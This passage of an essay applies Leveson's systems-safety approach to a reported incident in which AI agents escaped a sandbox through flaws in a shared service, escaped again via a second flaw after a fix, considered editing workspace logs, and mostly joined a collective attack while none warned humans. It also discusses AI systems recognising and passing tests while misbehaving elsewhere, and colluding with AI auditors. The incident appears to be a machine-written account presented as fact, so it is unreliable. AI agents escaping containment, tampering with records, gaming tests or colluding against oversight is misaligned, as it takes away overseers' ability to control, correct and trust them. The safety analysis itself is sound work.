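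Leveson's approach works well for much of the Hugging Face incident. The agents had to be kept off the internet, so an analyst following Leveson would ask what enforced that condition and how staff would learn that it had failed. A shared service with exploitable flaws enforced it, and nobody had switched on the monitors that were meant to detect a failure. The analyst could recommend repairs to both without deciding what the agents wanted.

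The approach is less reliable if a system hides its faults, because control depends on accurate information. Suppose an inspector tests a machine 300 times under random conditions and it never fails. If it failed 1 per cent of the time, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, so the inspector can be fairly confident that it fails less often than that. But an AI system that recognises tests and behaves well in them would pass all 300, however it behaved at other times. The light at Three Mile Island also misled the operators, but the valve did not behave differently when it was inspected.

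People also hide their mistakes, so companies have auditors check records that the staff being audited cannot alter. The same precaution can work for AI. In July, some agents realised that they could edit the logs in their own workspace but that these were not the records that counted. The precaution fails if the system can reach every record, or if the auditor is another AI system that colludes with it.

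Resistance to correction is harder to deal with. Suppose a test environment has 20 routes out and engineers close 19. If a random fault is equally likely to open any of the 20, the repairs remove 95 per cent of the risk. They remove much less if an agent keeps searching until it finds the last route, although they may still delay it until its time runs out. After the outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaw that agents had used to take over the shared service. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents then got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same service.

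Employees sometimes resist correction too, but they rarely all do so at once, and organisations count on some of them to object. For example, any sailor on an aircraft carrier is allowed to abort a landing. Copies of one model are less likely to dissent in this way. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that refused because it judged the attack malicious. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous guide to the affair, at least three agents considered warning a human, but the investigators found no evidence that any did.

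The reply therefore holds for AI systems that pursue goals openly and that people can still stop. Leveson's questions remain useful for a system that hides its faults or resists correction, but engineers cannot answer them with average failure rates and a clean test record. They have to assume that the system will look for the weakest point in its safeguards, as designers of bank vaults assume a thief will.
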